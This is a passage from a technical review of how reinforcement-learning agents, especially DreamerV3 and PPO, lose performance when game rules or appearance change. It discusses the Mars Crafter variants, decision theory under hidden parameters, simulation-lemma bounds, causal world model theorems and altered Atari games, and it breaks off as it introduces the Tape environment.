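The best-supported conclusion is that the altered rules themselves made Crafter training a poor preparation for two of the worlds, Task. Dep and Surv. Task. In both, a DreamerV3 trained only in Crafter earned far less than one trained in the altered world. The gaps of 5.8 and 7.4 points are too large to be trial-to-trial variation and probably too large to be differences between training runs. Both worlds kept Crafter's layout, and DreamerV3 learned to play well under the new rules when trained there.

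The broader claim that DreamerV3 loses reward whenever its world changes also holds for all seven worlds, though in four of them a new layout contributes to the fall. The fall ranges from 44% in the Survival world, where the transfer loss is uncertain, to 90% in the All three world, where difficulty accounts for most of it.

We can learn little from the experiment about the role of the world model. Tang and colleagues moved only DreamerV3 from Crafter to the altered worlds. Without the same test on PPO or another agent that learns without a world model, we can't tell whether having one made the drop in performance larger or smaller. They also measured only reward and score, not whether the model's predictions were wrong or improved over the course of a game. In Task. Dep, an agent could fail at the table because its model still predicts that wood will be enough, or because its actor carries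 on as before whatever the model predicts, and the reward would be equally low in either case.

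## What theory says an agent can know about a changed rule

No agent could avoid all of the transfer loss in Mars, because learning how an unfamiliar world works takes time and may reduce the agent's health. How much of the loss a better agent could avoid depends on what its training implied about rules that might change, and on whether it uses its first moves to learn the current rules.

### Families of worlds with a hidden rule

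Theorists call an environment a Markov decision process (MDP) if its next state depends only on the current state and action. To describe rule changes, they use a whole family of MDPs. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) writes the dynamics of one member, $b$, as

$$T(s' \mid s, a, \theta_b)$$

All members have the same states, actions and rewards, and differ only in the parameter $\theta_b$. The agent cannot see this parameter, which stays fixed for the whole task. If the agent knew $\theta_b$, it would face an ordinary MDP. In *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) let the hidden parameter, which they call the context, change the rewards as well. Their example is a website whose visitors react differently depending on age, location and device.

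Mars is close to a hidden-parameter family. Its worlds have the same blocks, actions and achievements, and $\theta$ corresponds to the data file that holds the rules. Training in ordinary Crafter gives an agent experience of only one of these worlds, the one with $\theta = \theta_0$. With enough practice, the agent can learn $T(s' \mid s, a, \theta_0)$ very accurately, at least for the actions it tries. But that experience does not determine the dynamics for any other value of $\theta$.

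Two learners with different prior assumptions can make the same predictions after training in one world and then expect different things in a new one. One might assume that mining stone yields stone in every world, while the other assumes that each world has its own yield for stone, drawn at random and then fixed. After the first few blocks in Crafter, both predict stone every time, and further practice there won't change that, because the data fit both assumptions. In a new world, the first learner still expects stone, while the second has no firm expectation and a reason to check.

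The overview *Reinforcement Learning* gives randomly generated game levels as an example of contexts. It also distinguishes generalising across environments from generalising across states within one environment. Crafter's random maps are contexts too, but they differ only in layout.

### The best policy for an uncertain world

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) worked out what an agent should do when its training leaves several worlds possible. They start with a prior $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M})$, the probability of each possible MDP $\mathcal{M}$ before training. Updating the prior on the training data $\mathcal{D}$ gives a posterior, $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$, which rules out the worlds that conflict with the data.

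They then describe the test as a game in which chance draws one world from the posterior at the start of each episode, and the agent plays in it without knowing which one it is. This is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. Here the hidden part is the identity of the world. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP, since it arises from the agent's lack of knowledge, even if everything in the world itself is visible. Writing $J$ for expected return, they show that

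$$J_{\text{epistemic POMDP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big]$$

The right-hand side is a policy's expected return at test time, so the best policy for the epistemic POMDP also maximizes that return. This holds only if the true world is drawn from the prior $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M})$. If the prior gives altered rules no weight, there is no guarantee for a world that has them.

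The best policy generally needs memory, because early events in an episode are evidence about which world the agent is in, and a good agent changes its behaviour accordingly. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and names its category. A wrong guess incurs a penalty of 1, and the agent then guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained a deep Q-network, a model-free agent that learns the value of each action, on 10,000 pictures. When it guessed wrong on a new picture, it repeated the same guess on every later try. An agent that ruled out each failed answer and tried the next most likely one did better on new pictures, although both did equally well on the training pictures. A Crafter-trained agent that kept hitting a tree that yields nothing would be making the same mistake as the deep Q-network.

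Ordinary training can't be relied on to produce the better behaviour, because a policy that is ideal in nearly every world may be a bad choice overall. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with an action that earns 1 per step in most worlds but carries a large penalty in a few. Suppose the penalty is 100 per step in 1% of worlds. Always taking the action is optimal in the other 99%, but it loses an average of 0.01 per step across all worlds. Choosing at random between the action and doing nothing loses half as much.

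Adding random variety to an agent's actions, as DreamerV3's entropy term does in training, is not a general remedy either, because exploration has to follow what the agent is uncertain about. One proof uses a maze of left–right choices with the exit at either the far left or the far right. An agent without memory should choose a side at random once and stick to it, which succeeds half the time. If it instead chooses randomly at every level of a ten-level maze, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average.

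Approximating the epistemic POMDP also helped in practice. Ghosh and colleagues trained four PPO policies on overlapping samples of game levels, penalized them for disagreeing, and combined them. They tested the combined policy on four games from Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. On new levels, it beat ordinary PPO in three games and matched it in the fourth. Trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, ordinary PPO got worse on new levels as training went on, and ended up worse than the random policy it started from. These tests changed the games' levels but not their rules.

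### When it pays to test the lava

Suppose an agent has to get past a field of lava. Its best policy depends on $p$, the probability that the lava is safe. Crossing earns a reward of 10 if the lava is safe and 0 if it kills the agent. Going the long way round earns 6 in either case. The agent can also test the lava safely, which reduces its reward by 1, then cross or go round depending on the result.

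| Plan | Lava is safe | Lava kills | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross untested | 10 | 0 | $10p$ |
| Take the long way | 6 | 6 | $6$ |
| Test, then choose | 9 | 5 | $9p + 5(1-p) = 5 + 4p$ |

Testing is worth more than taking the long way when $5 + 4p > 6$, which means $p > 0.25$. It is worth more than crossing untested when $5 + 4p > 10p$, which means $p < 5/6$. At $p = 0.5$, testing is worth 7, the long way 6 and crossing untested 5.

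An agent that knew whether the lava was safe would never test it. It would cross safe lava and get 10, instead of the 9 it would get by testing first, and it would avoid deadly lava and get 6 instead of 5. Testing is the best plan when the agent doesn't know which world it is in. Training one expert for each world and combining their habits would not produce this plan, because neither expert would have a reason to test.

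The value of the best plan is the largest of $6$, $5 + 4p$ and $10p$. Its graph against $p$ is made of straight segments that get steeper as $p$ grows. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proves that the value has this shape for any finite number of steps when an agent tracks its beliefs about the current state and the unknown change. Existing planning methods for POMDPs rely on this shape, so they can in principle handle unknown rule changes.

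An agent trained only where lava kills learns not to test the lava, because in every rollout it imagines, a test would lose 1 point and confirm what it already predicts. It behaves as if $p$ were 0. In a world where lava is safe, it takes the long way and earns 6, while an agent trained there earns 10, so the transfer loss is 4. An agent that tests earns 9, so finding out the rule accounts for 1 point of the loss and the other 3 come from never testing. Training only where lava is safe is more dangerous, because that agent acts as if $p$ were 1, crosses, and earns 0 where lava kills, whereas an agent that tests first would earn 5.

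Testing is not always worthwhile. If lava is safe in only one altered world in ten, the long way is the better plan, even though it loses 4 points in that rare world. There may also be no test that loses only a few points. In one Mars world, for example, an agent that tests coal by stepping on it dies. Without a test, the lava agent should cross only if $p$ exceeds 0.6, and at $p = 0.5$ its best expected score falls from 7 to 6.

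The transfer losses that Tang and colleagues report for Mars combine what an agent loses while finding out the changed rules with what it loses by failing to find them out. Separating the two would require a probability for each possible rule and the loss from each way of checking it, and they give neither.

### How a small error in the model grows

A world model can also be slightly wrong about everything, or completely wrong about one thing. The simulation lemma limits how far such errors can distort the estimated value of a policy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a short proof. Take a fixed policy, a discount factor below 1, and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ that the model gets right. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest one-step error, measured for each state and action as half the summed difference between true and predicted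 probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 if the model rules out everything that can really happen. If $V$ is the policy's true value and $\hat V$ its value in the model, then in every state

$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof splits the difference in value into two parts:

$$V - \hat V = \gamma \sum_{s'} (P - \hat P)\,\hat V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} P\,\big(V(s') - \hat V(s')\big)$$

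Here $P$ and $\hat P$ are the true and predicted probabilities of the next state, averaged over the policy's actions. The first sum is the error in value from one wrong prediction. No value can exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so this error is at most $\gamma\varepsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is the same difference in value one step later, so it contains the errors from every later step. Summing these errors with discounting gives the other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

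That factor is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps an agent looks ahead. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the possible value error grows with the square of this horizon. With DreamerV3's $\gamma = 0.997$, the effective horizon is about 333 steps, so a one-step error of 0.1% could distort a policy's value by up to 33% of the maximum possible return. For a one-step error of 1%, the formula gives over 300%, so it sets no meaningful limit.

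*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) replaces the formula with a bound that cannot be tightened, even in its constants. The new bound grows less than proportionally with the error in the dynamics, because a rollout that has already gone wrong can't lose the same future reward again. Suppose the model's forecast agrees with reality with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ at each step. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the probability that a rollout still matches reality is 86% after 15 steps, 37% after 100 and under 4% after 333. If everything after the first mistake counts as lost, the largest possible distortion is 25% of the maximum return for a 0.1% error and 77% for a 1% error. These are still worst cases, since a model can be wrong about the texture of grass at every step without reducing the agent's return.

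After a rule change, the model may be wrong about one action and still perfect for every other. Where it predicts stone with certainty and the world gives a diamond, $\varepsilon$ is 1. Because the lemma uses the largest error anywhere, it then guarantees nothing. The *Survey* also gives a version that uses the average error over the situations in the training data, plus a term for how far the policy differs from the one that collected the data. But this average error can be tiny even when the agent fails completely.

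Suppose an agent can earn 1 for each of ten achievements, and each achievement requires the one before, as on the way from wood to a diamond. The agent's model is wrong only about the requirement for one achievement, and the agent plans accordingly and never recovers. It earns 9 if the error concerns the last achievement and 0 if it concerns the first, though the model's average one-step error may be the same in both cases, such as one wrong prediction in a thousand steps. We can therefore infer little about reward from a low average error unless we also know where in the chain the errors lie. In Mars's Task. Dep world, for example, 14 of the 22 achievements depend on a table whose material requirements have changed.

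### Agents robust to every change must have a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, for a large class of changes, agents cannot succeed without an accurate model of their world.

In the theorem, the environment is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a probability for each value of a variable given its causes. An intervention changes part of this system from outside. The theorem concerns local interventions, which fix a variable at some value or relabel its values without regard to other variables. Swapping what each block yields is a relabelling of this kind. Making a table require diamonds instead of wood is a larger change, because the table now depends on a different variable.

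The theorem makes three main assumptions. First, the agent's decision affects its utility directly and doesn't alter the environment variables that affect that utility. Second, the best decision depends on how the environment works, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn. Third, the agent chooses optimally after every local intervention and every random mixture of them, knowing which one took place. Under these conditions, its choices are enough to identify the causal network of all the variables that affect its utility, including the arrows and probabilities. This holds for almost all environments, and the only exceptions are those whose probabilities balance exactly.

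The proof reads the network off the agent's choices, and the lava field can illustrate how. Suppose the agent may only cross or go round, without a test, and we want to know how likely lava is to be safe when it doesn't rain. Call this unknown probability $u$. We tell the agent that with probability $q$ someone has stopped the rain, and that otherwise someone has made the lava safe. Crossing is then worth $10qu + 10(1-q)$, and the long way is worth 6. An optimal agent crosses when $q$ is small. If $u$ is below 0.6, it switches to the long way at exactly

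$$q_{\text{crit}} = \frac{0.4}{1-u}$$

If the agent switches at $q = 0.5$, we can conclude that $u = 0.2$. We can then force rain and repeat the procedure to get a second probability. If the two probabilities differ, rain affects whether lava is safe, and we have inferred a causal arrow from the agent's choices. Richens and Everitt work backwards this way from the utility to its causes, then to the causes of those causes.

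They also prove an approximate version, since real agents are not optimal. If the agent's expected utility always stays within $\delta$ of the best possible, its choices determine an approximate network. For small $\delta$, the errors in the network's probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and the network may miss weak causal links. They also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies for any known intervention, including those that change what a variable depends on.

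The result also means that if two causal networks fit the training data equally well but require different decisions after a change, no learning method can guarantee good decisions in both cases. Richens and Everitt give the example of two variables that a learner has only observed together. Even unlimited data of this kind generally can't show which one causes the other. An agent in Crafter can learn more than a passive observer because it can act and see what follows, but none of its 17 actions changes a rule.

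### Agents that can reach many goals must have a model too

The follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), keeps the world fixed and varies the goal. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach this state, then take that action, then reach another state", and the number of steps is the goal's depth. The world must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules must not change over time. The agent must choose its actions deterministically and, for every goal up to depth $n$, succeed with a probability at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible.

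From such an agent's choices, one can compute an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$ in its world, with

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent bets on how often something will happen. In Crafter, interacting with grass yields a sapling one time in ten. Suppose the agent must interact with grass 20 times, and must first move left to commit to getting at most $r$ saplings or right to commit to getting more than $r$. With $r = 1$, the agent should go right, since the chance of more than one sapling is 61%. With $r = 2$, it should go left, since the chance of two or fewer is 68%. The value of $r$ at which it switches shows that it expects about two saplings in 20 attempts.

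For a probability of 0.1 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, goals of depth 101 allow an estimate to within 0.045. With goals of depth 11, the error can be as large as 0.14, more than the probability itself, so an agent with short goals need not have learned about rare events. Rules that always hold are easier to infer. If stone always yields stone, one of the two bets cannot succeed, and any agent with $\delta$ below 1 must choose the other. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

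The 2025 theorem covers agents that pursue new goals in a familiar world. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than this. In Crafter, for example, darkness and extra zombies come together. An agent that predicts both can pursue any goal there without knowing whether darkness causes the extra zombies, but it would need that knowledge to adapt if a rule change removed the night. An agent with a perfect model of ordinary Crafter would therefore satisfy the 2025 theorem and could still fail in Mars.

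### Objections to the theorems

The 2024 theorem doesn't cover tasks in which the agent's actions change the environment, so it doesn't apply to Crafter or almost any other game. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction only simplified the proof. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, showing that an agent that adapts to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model even when its actions affect the environment.

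The 2025 theorem has a similar gap, because a Crafter agent sees only part of the map and chooses its actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to both conditions. An agent with a random policy still needs the knowledge, but the estimate of it is less precise and requires $\delta$ to be below one half. In the example with depth 101, the error limit rises from 0.045 to about 0.085.

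A more serious complaint is that no real agent is equally good at everything. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. All of them failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the dynamics with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses uneven skill with a separate guarantee for each transition, based only on goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition. This suits a game like Crafter, where an agent may have learned exactly what cows do but very little about iron.

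The goals in the 2025 proof are also unusual, since agents are rarely asked to repeat an action a hundred times and bet on the count. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers the usual case of an agent that maximises one reward. If all possible dynamics are equally likely beforehand, an optimal policy in a world with $N$ states and $m$ actions contains $N \log_2 m$ bits of information about that world. For 20 states and 5 actions this is 46 bits, while the dynamics consist of 1,900 independent probabilities. According to an explainer on the forum LessWrong, many goals can be reached without full knowledge of the world, so success at them doesn't prove that an agent has a complete model. This objection is correct, and it applies to Crafter. Because Crafter offers a single reward, neither theorem implies that a PPO agent that plays it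 well must contain a full model of its rules. DreamerV3 has an explicit model because it was designed with one, but the accuracy of that model has to be measured.

The 2024 theorem relies on a very strong premise, that an agent chooses correctly after every possible intervention. Such an agent has already answered every causal question, so the theorem might seem to assume what it proves. But the agent's answers are only decisions, and it is not obvious that they should reveal the probabilities of variables it never observes. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that agents robust to fewer changes would reveal less, but expect that part of the network could still be recovered. Their theorem does not establish how much a handful of altered worlds would reveal.

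### What a failure implies

The theorems imply that an agent that copes with every change has a causal model, so an agent without one will fail after some change. They don't imply that an agent that fails has no causal model.

DreamerV3 could have failed in Mars even with a perfect causal model of Crafter. Richens and Everitt's converse guarantees good policies only for someone who knows what has changed, and DreamerV3 was not told that tables now require diamonds. An agent that knows what has changed may still plan badly, and Richens and colleagues point out that their method can then miss knowledge the agent has. Even if DreamerV3's model had registered the unexpected outcome, this might not have helped, because the actor chooses actions without using the model's forecasts.

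The low rewards show that DreamerV3 lacks the robustness the 2024 theorem assumes, so we can't use the theorem to infer what DreamerV3's model contains. To find out, we would have to examine the model's predictions directly, before and after the agent has observed the new rule's effects.

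## Tests on altered versions of arcade and survival games

Agents without a world model also lose much of their reward when their games change. Researchers found this in an arcade game seven years before Mars, and it happened in later tests even when the change made the game easier.

### Early tests in Breakout and Crafter

In Breakout the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a model-free method older than PPO, on the standard game and then tested it on several variants without further training, including one with a wall in the middle of the screen and one with a randomly placed target. In every variant A3C did worse than a Schema Network, which learns a model of objects and causes, such as a brick disappearing when the ball hits it, and uses the model to plan its moves. If anything, the scoring favoured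 A3C, because its results average the best two of five training runs, while the Schema Network results average all five.

These variants change the layout of Breakout but keep its dynamics. Kansky and colleagues point out that a model that has learned the dynamics from one variant could in theory play the others perfectly by planning. Such a model would help much less in a world like Mars's Task. Dep, where the learned dynamics are wrong. DreamerV3 might not have had the same advantage even in Breakout, because it doesn't plan while it plays. A Schema Network also starts from a list of objects instead of pixels, so its success may be due as much to its input as to its model.

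Two years before Mars, *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents* (Stanić et al., 2022) tested agents on versions of Crafter that changed the appearance and number of objects but kept the rules. Existing agents failed to generalise to these versions, although tuned agents trained for more than a million steps unlocked almost all of the achievements in ordinary Crafter. New agents that represent the screen as a set of separate objects did better. These results make the large loss in Mars's Terrain world less surprising, since that world also changed the scenery and kept the rules.

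### Changing a game through its memory

The largest set of altered games is *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), which modifies games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Reinforcement learning researchers have used these games as a standard test for over a decade. The games' source code is not openly available, so *HackAtari* changes their rules by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs.

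In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars. Setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Another group of cells controls how the cars move, and giving them all the same value makes the cars drive in line. In Pong, two cells hold the position of the opponent's paddle, but only one of them can be used to move it. Changing the other has no effect because the game restores its value at the next step.

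The 2024 release had 50 variants of 16 games, and the collection has since grown to more than 220 variants. Such totals depend on how one counts combinations. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests 25 variants of Breakout alone, made by combining five paddle colours with five brick colours.

Editing memory can change only what is stored there, so it is mostly good for switching something off or holding it still. For example, it can remove the monkeys that attack the player in Kangaroo. It can't easily make an action produce a different result, as Mars does when it makes stone yield a diamond.

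### Why test on easier games

The main HackAtari study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, May 2025), tested trained agents on about 30 variants of 17 games, most of them chosen to be simpler than the originals. Earlier robustness tests had mostly made games harder, which makes people struggle too. A lower score in a maze with more enemies therefore doesn't show whether an agent learned the wrong thing, but if the score drops when there are fewer enemies, difficulty is no longer the obvious explanation.

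The agents were model-free and did not include DreamerV3. They included PPO and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game in parallel. The study also tested SCoBots, which turn the picture into a list of objects, compute readable quantities such as the distance between two objects, and choose actions based on those quantities. Agents systematically lost performance on the simplified games, though IMPALA and the SCoBots held up better than the others.

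The study measures losses by the performance change, PC. If $A$ is the agent's score minus the score of random play in the same version of the game, then

$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{A_{\text{modified}} - A_{\text{original}}}{|A_{\text{original}}|}$$

A value of 0 means that the agent is as far above random play as before, and −1 means that it now does no better than random. This measure includes the random-play baseline that the Mars experiment lacks. But it doesn't compare the agent with one trained on the altered game, so it is still affected by changes in how much an agent can score there.

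*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving several of the same researchers, rebuilds the games from scratch so that their rules can be edited directly, for instance by moving the ladders in Kangaroo or turning bonuses into penalties. The researchers trained PPO three times in each of 15 ordinary games and tested it in modified versions. It performed worse in most of them, including simplified games and games where only the look of the objects had changed, and it rarely improved.

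### Pong with an opponent that stands still

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and tries to return the ball. The first to 21 points wins, and the agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's. The computer-controlled opponent normally follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle tends to go where the ball is going, so an agent can learn to position its own paddle by watching the opponent. This is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not the reason the action is right. The agent needs its paddle to be where the ball is going, wherever the opponent is. In ordinary Pong, an agent that follows the opponent may earn the same score as one that follows the ball, so training would not correct the shortcut.

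The Lazy Enemy variant breaks the link by keeping the opponent's paddle still after it returns the ball, until the agent hits the ball back. The program compares the ball's position at successive steps. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the program resets the opponent's paddle to the position where it last touched the ball. The ball and the agent's paddle behave as before.

In the 2024 test, a PPO agent trained on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 in that game, roughly a 21 to 5 win. Against the lazy opponent, the same agent averaged −12.6, roughly a 21 to 8 loss. A PPO agent trained against the lazy opponent reached 18.1, so the variant is no harder for PPO to learn than the original. Random play scored −20.1 against the lazy opponent, so the original agent improved on random play by about a fifth as much as the agent trained on the variant.

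In earlier Pong experiments that Delfosse and colleagues cite, agents also could no longer catch the ball when the opponent was invisible. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affect an agent's choice, had not exposed the problem because they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect from an agent that understood the game.

The same thing happens in CoinRun, a game where the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, and agents learned to run to the end rather than to the coin.

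### Freeway with stopped cars

In Freeway, the player earns a point each time the chicken reaches the far side of the road, and a car that hits the chicken pushes it back. When all the cars stand still, the chicken can cross safely, so the game is easier for a player who understands why cars are dangerous. Yet the project page by Delfosse and Blüml (2025) lists crossing a road without moving traffic among the simple tasks at which the agents fail.

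The score alone doesn't show why, but the usual design of these agents suggests a possible cause. A standard Atari agent sees the last four frames and has no other memory. In training, it learned to wait when a car was close to the chicken, which worked because the car drove on. In the altered game the car never leaves, so if the agent waits, the next four frames look almost exactly like the last four. An agent that always takes its most probable action will then keep waiting. The deep Q-network of Ghosh and colleagues got stuck in a similar way when it repeated the same wrong guess at the same picture.

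Two other Freeway variants had milder effects. PPO's score fell from 31.4 crossings to 20.4 when all the cars drove at the same speed, and to 24.6 when they were all black. Changing only the cars' colour lowered the score by over half as much as changing their speeds.

### Easier for whom?

The 2024 paper is especially useful because it also trains PPO in the variants and reports scores for random play there. In the table of its results, the "skill kept" column is calculated from these scores. It is the original agent's improvement over random play divided by the improvement of an agent trained in that variant.

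| Game and change | PPO, ordinary game | Same PPO, variant | PPO trained in variant | Random play, variant | Skill kept | People, ordinary → variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 | 14% | 0.6 → −12.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 7,320 → 50,000 |
| Freeway, aligned cars | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 0 | 70% | 21.7 → 22.4 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 0 | 75% | 21.7 → 29.3 |
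| Frostbite, static ice | 313 | 265 | 991 | 59 | 22% | 4,916 → 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 135 | 15% | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −20.1 | 20% | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 109 | 36% | 640 → 726 |

In seven of the nine variants, a natively trained PPO agent earned at least 90% of what it earned in the ordinary game, and in four of those it earned more, so difficulty can explain little or none of the fall in these seven. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between blocks of ice, the original agent's score barely fell, but a natively trained agent could earn three times as much in the variant. The change therefore did more harm than the first two columns show.

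Donkey Kong and Kangaroo weaken the argument from easier games. Without barrels or monkeys, people reached the top of the level safely and scored far more than before. PPO agents trained on the original games scored 0, but so did those trained on the variants. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents had never received a reward for reaching the end of the level. They had earned their points along the way, for example by punching monkeys, so removing the danger also removed the rewards they had learned to get. The variants are therefore harder than the originals for PPO, though they are easy for someone who knows that the aim is to climb.

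A drop in performance on an easier game therefore isn't enough to show that an agent learned the wrong habits, either. The game has to be easier for the agent, and the only way to confirm that is to train an agent on the altered version from the start. By this standard, the evidence is strong for Pong but not for Kangaroo, although PPO clearly didn't play Kangaroo the way its designers intended.

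### How people did

In the 2024 paper, people practised the ordinary game and then played both versions. Their average scores rose in every variant except one-armed Boxing, though each average may come from as few as three players. In the much larger 2025 study, 160 people finished and Delfosse and colleagues analysed the results of 128. Unlike the agents, people did not systematically get worse when a game became simpler.

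This contrast is in how scores changed, and people did not always play better than the agents. In ordinary Pong, the people in the 2024 test lost badly, averaging −13.7, while PPO won easily. Against the lazy opponent, people averaged −12.2, almost the same as PPO, whose play had collapsed. In one-armed Boxing, PPO still scored higher than they did. It had lost nearly all of its advantage over beginners but still played at least as well as they did.

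People also had two advantages over the agents. They already knew that a parked car is harmless, while the agents started with random weights and had seen only moving cars. People could also learn while playing the variant, but the agents' weights stayed fixed. The comparison shows that the simplified games are easy for a player with ordinary knowledge of the world, but it doesn't show which of these advantages an agent would need.

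### Are the agents only confused by unfamiliar pictures?

Removing a car or freezing a paddle also produces screens that never occurred in training. An agent might have learned how the game works and still fail because its network responds unpredictably to a new image.

Some changes can break an agent without altering the game. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trimmed a random part of the empty border around the screen, which shifts the picture slightly without cutting any of it off. A PPO agent that learned from pixels lost 88% of its performance. The rules, the objects and their arrangement stayed the same, so the low score doesn't show that the agent misunderstood the game.

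Delfosse and colleagues distinguish changes of colour from changes in how a game behaves, and note that the second kind introduces no new pixel values. In Pong with a lazy opponent, the ball and paddles look exactly as they did in training, and only their combination is new. This answers only part of the objection, because a new combination of familiar things can make a network fail, as a new colour can. But an agent that had learned to use only the ball would not fail here. PPO's choice of action depends on the opponent's position, which should not matter, whether it follows the opponent by a simple rule or responds erratically when the opponent is in the wrong place.

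In the follow-up, *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues concede that not every modification is a meaningful test of generalisation, because some change the aim of the game, its difficulty or the best way to play it. They recommend reporting changes to visuals, dynamics and reward separately.

Derstroff and colleagues also found that an agent's input format can make a large difference. They trained two versions of each agent on lists of objects, one with each object's position on the screen and the other with positions relative to the player. Both versions used the same learning method and network. The table shows how much performance each agent lost without retraining.

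| Agent | Shifted picture | HackAtari variants |
|---|---|---|
| PPO from pixels | 88% | 7% |
| Simple network, screen positions | 44% | 62% |
| Simple network, relative positions | 5% | 7% |
| Transformer, screen positions | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative positions | about 1% | 4% |

Shifting the picture does not change relative positions, so the small losses in that column for the agents that use them are chance variation. The HackAtari column is more informative because those variants change the games themselves. Using relative positions instead of screen positions reduced the loss there from 62% to 7% in one network and from 30% to 4% in the other. With screen positions, both networks did worse than PPO from pixels. A list of objects is evidently not enough by itself to make an agent robust, and it may matter that the more robust SCoBots also use relations between objects.

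The 7% for PPO from pixels is hard to reconcile with the collapses in the 2024 table. The games, variants and measure were all different. Derstroff and colleagues average over the middle half of the results, so a few complete collapses don't affect the figure. They also measure performance from the lowest possible score instead of from random play. In one-armed Boxing, where the lowest score is −100, PPO's fall from 90.9 to 1.9 would count as keeping 53% of its performance, even though it kept only 14% of a natively trained agent's advantage over random play. These differences in measurement explain some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. Severe losses are common in altered Atari games, but a standard agent doesn't suffer them in every set of variants.

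### Shortcuts and the failures in Mars

Shortcut learning can explain some of DreamerV3's losses in Mars better than others. For example, heading for the mountains to find coal is a shortcut, since only the coal's location matters, and this habit fails in the Terrain world.

In Crafter, an agent that hit a tree to get wood was not relying on a shortcut, because trees really were the source of wood until the rule changed. Even an agent that used no shortcuts therefore had to discover something new to do well in the Task. Dep world.

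An agent that has learned to meet the ball in Pong needs no new skill to play against the lazy opponent. Almost none of the loss comes from having to discover a changed rule, so a better-trained agent could have avoided it from the first point onwards. The Atari results are therefore stronger evidence of bad habits than the Mars results, but they show less about how agents cope with a rule they could not have known.

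The later Atari studies also don't show whether a world model would help. DreamerV3's model learns to reconstruct the whole screen, so it has to represent the ball in Pong even if an agent could win by tracking only the opponent's paddle. But its actor could still learn to follow the paddle, because the opponent would follow the ball as usual in every imagined rollout.

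## Tests that change only the rule, and measurements of the model's predictions

In Mars and the Atari variants, rule changes often come with changes of layout or appearance. In *TAPE*, Pan (2026) designed a game in which only the rule can change, and measured how often agents succeed and how well a DreamerV3-style model predicts the next state. Three other recent studies measured the predictions of world models in altered rooms, in new tasks and under altered physics. These measurements help researchers identify which part of an agent fails when its world changes, which they could not do from the rewards in Mars.

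### Tape: a row of cells and a hidden rule

Tape is a row of 32 cells, each white (0) or black (1). At each step the agent flips one cell, and then a rule recolours the whole row at once. A cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and the colours of its two neighbours, with the two ends of the row counting as neighbours. The agent has 32 steps to make every cell white.

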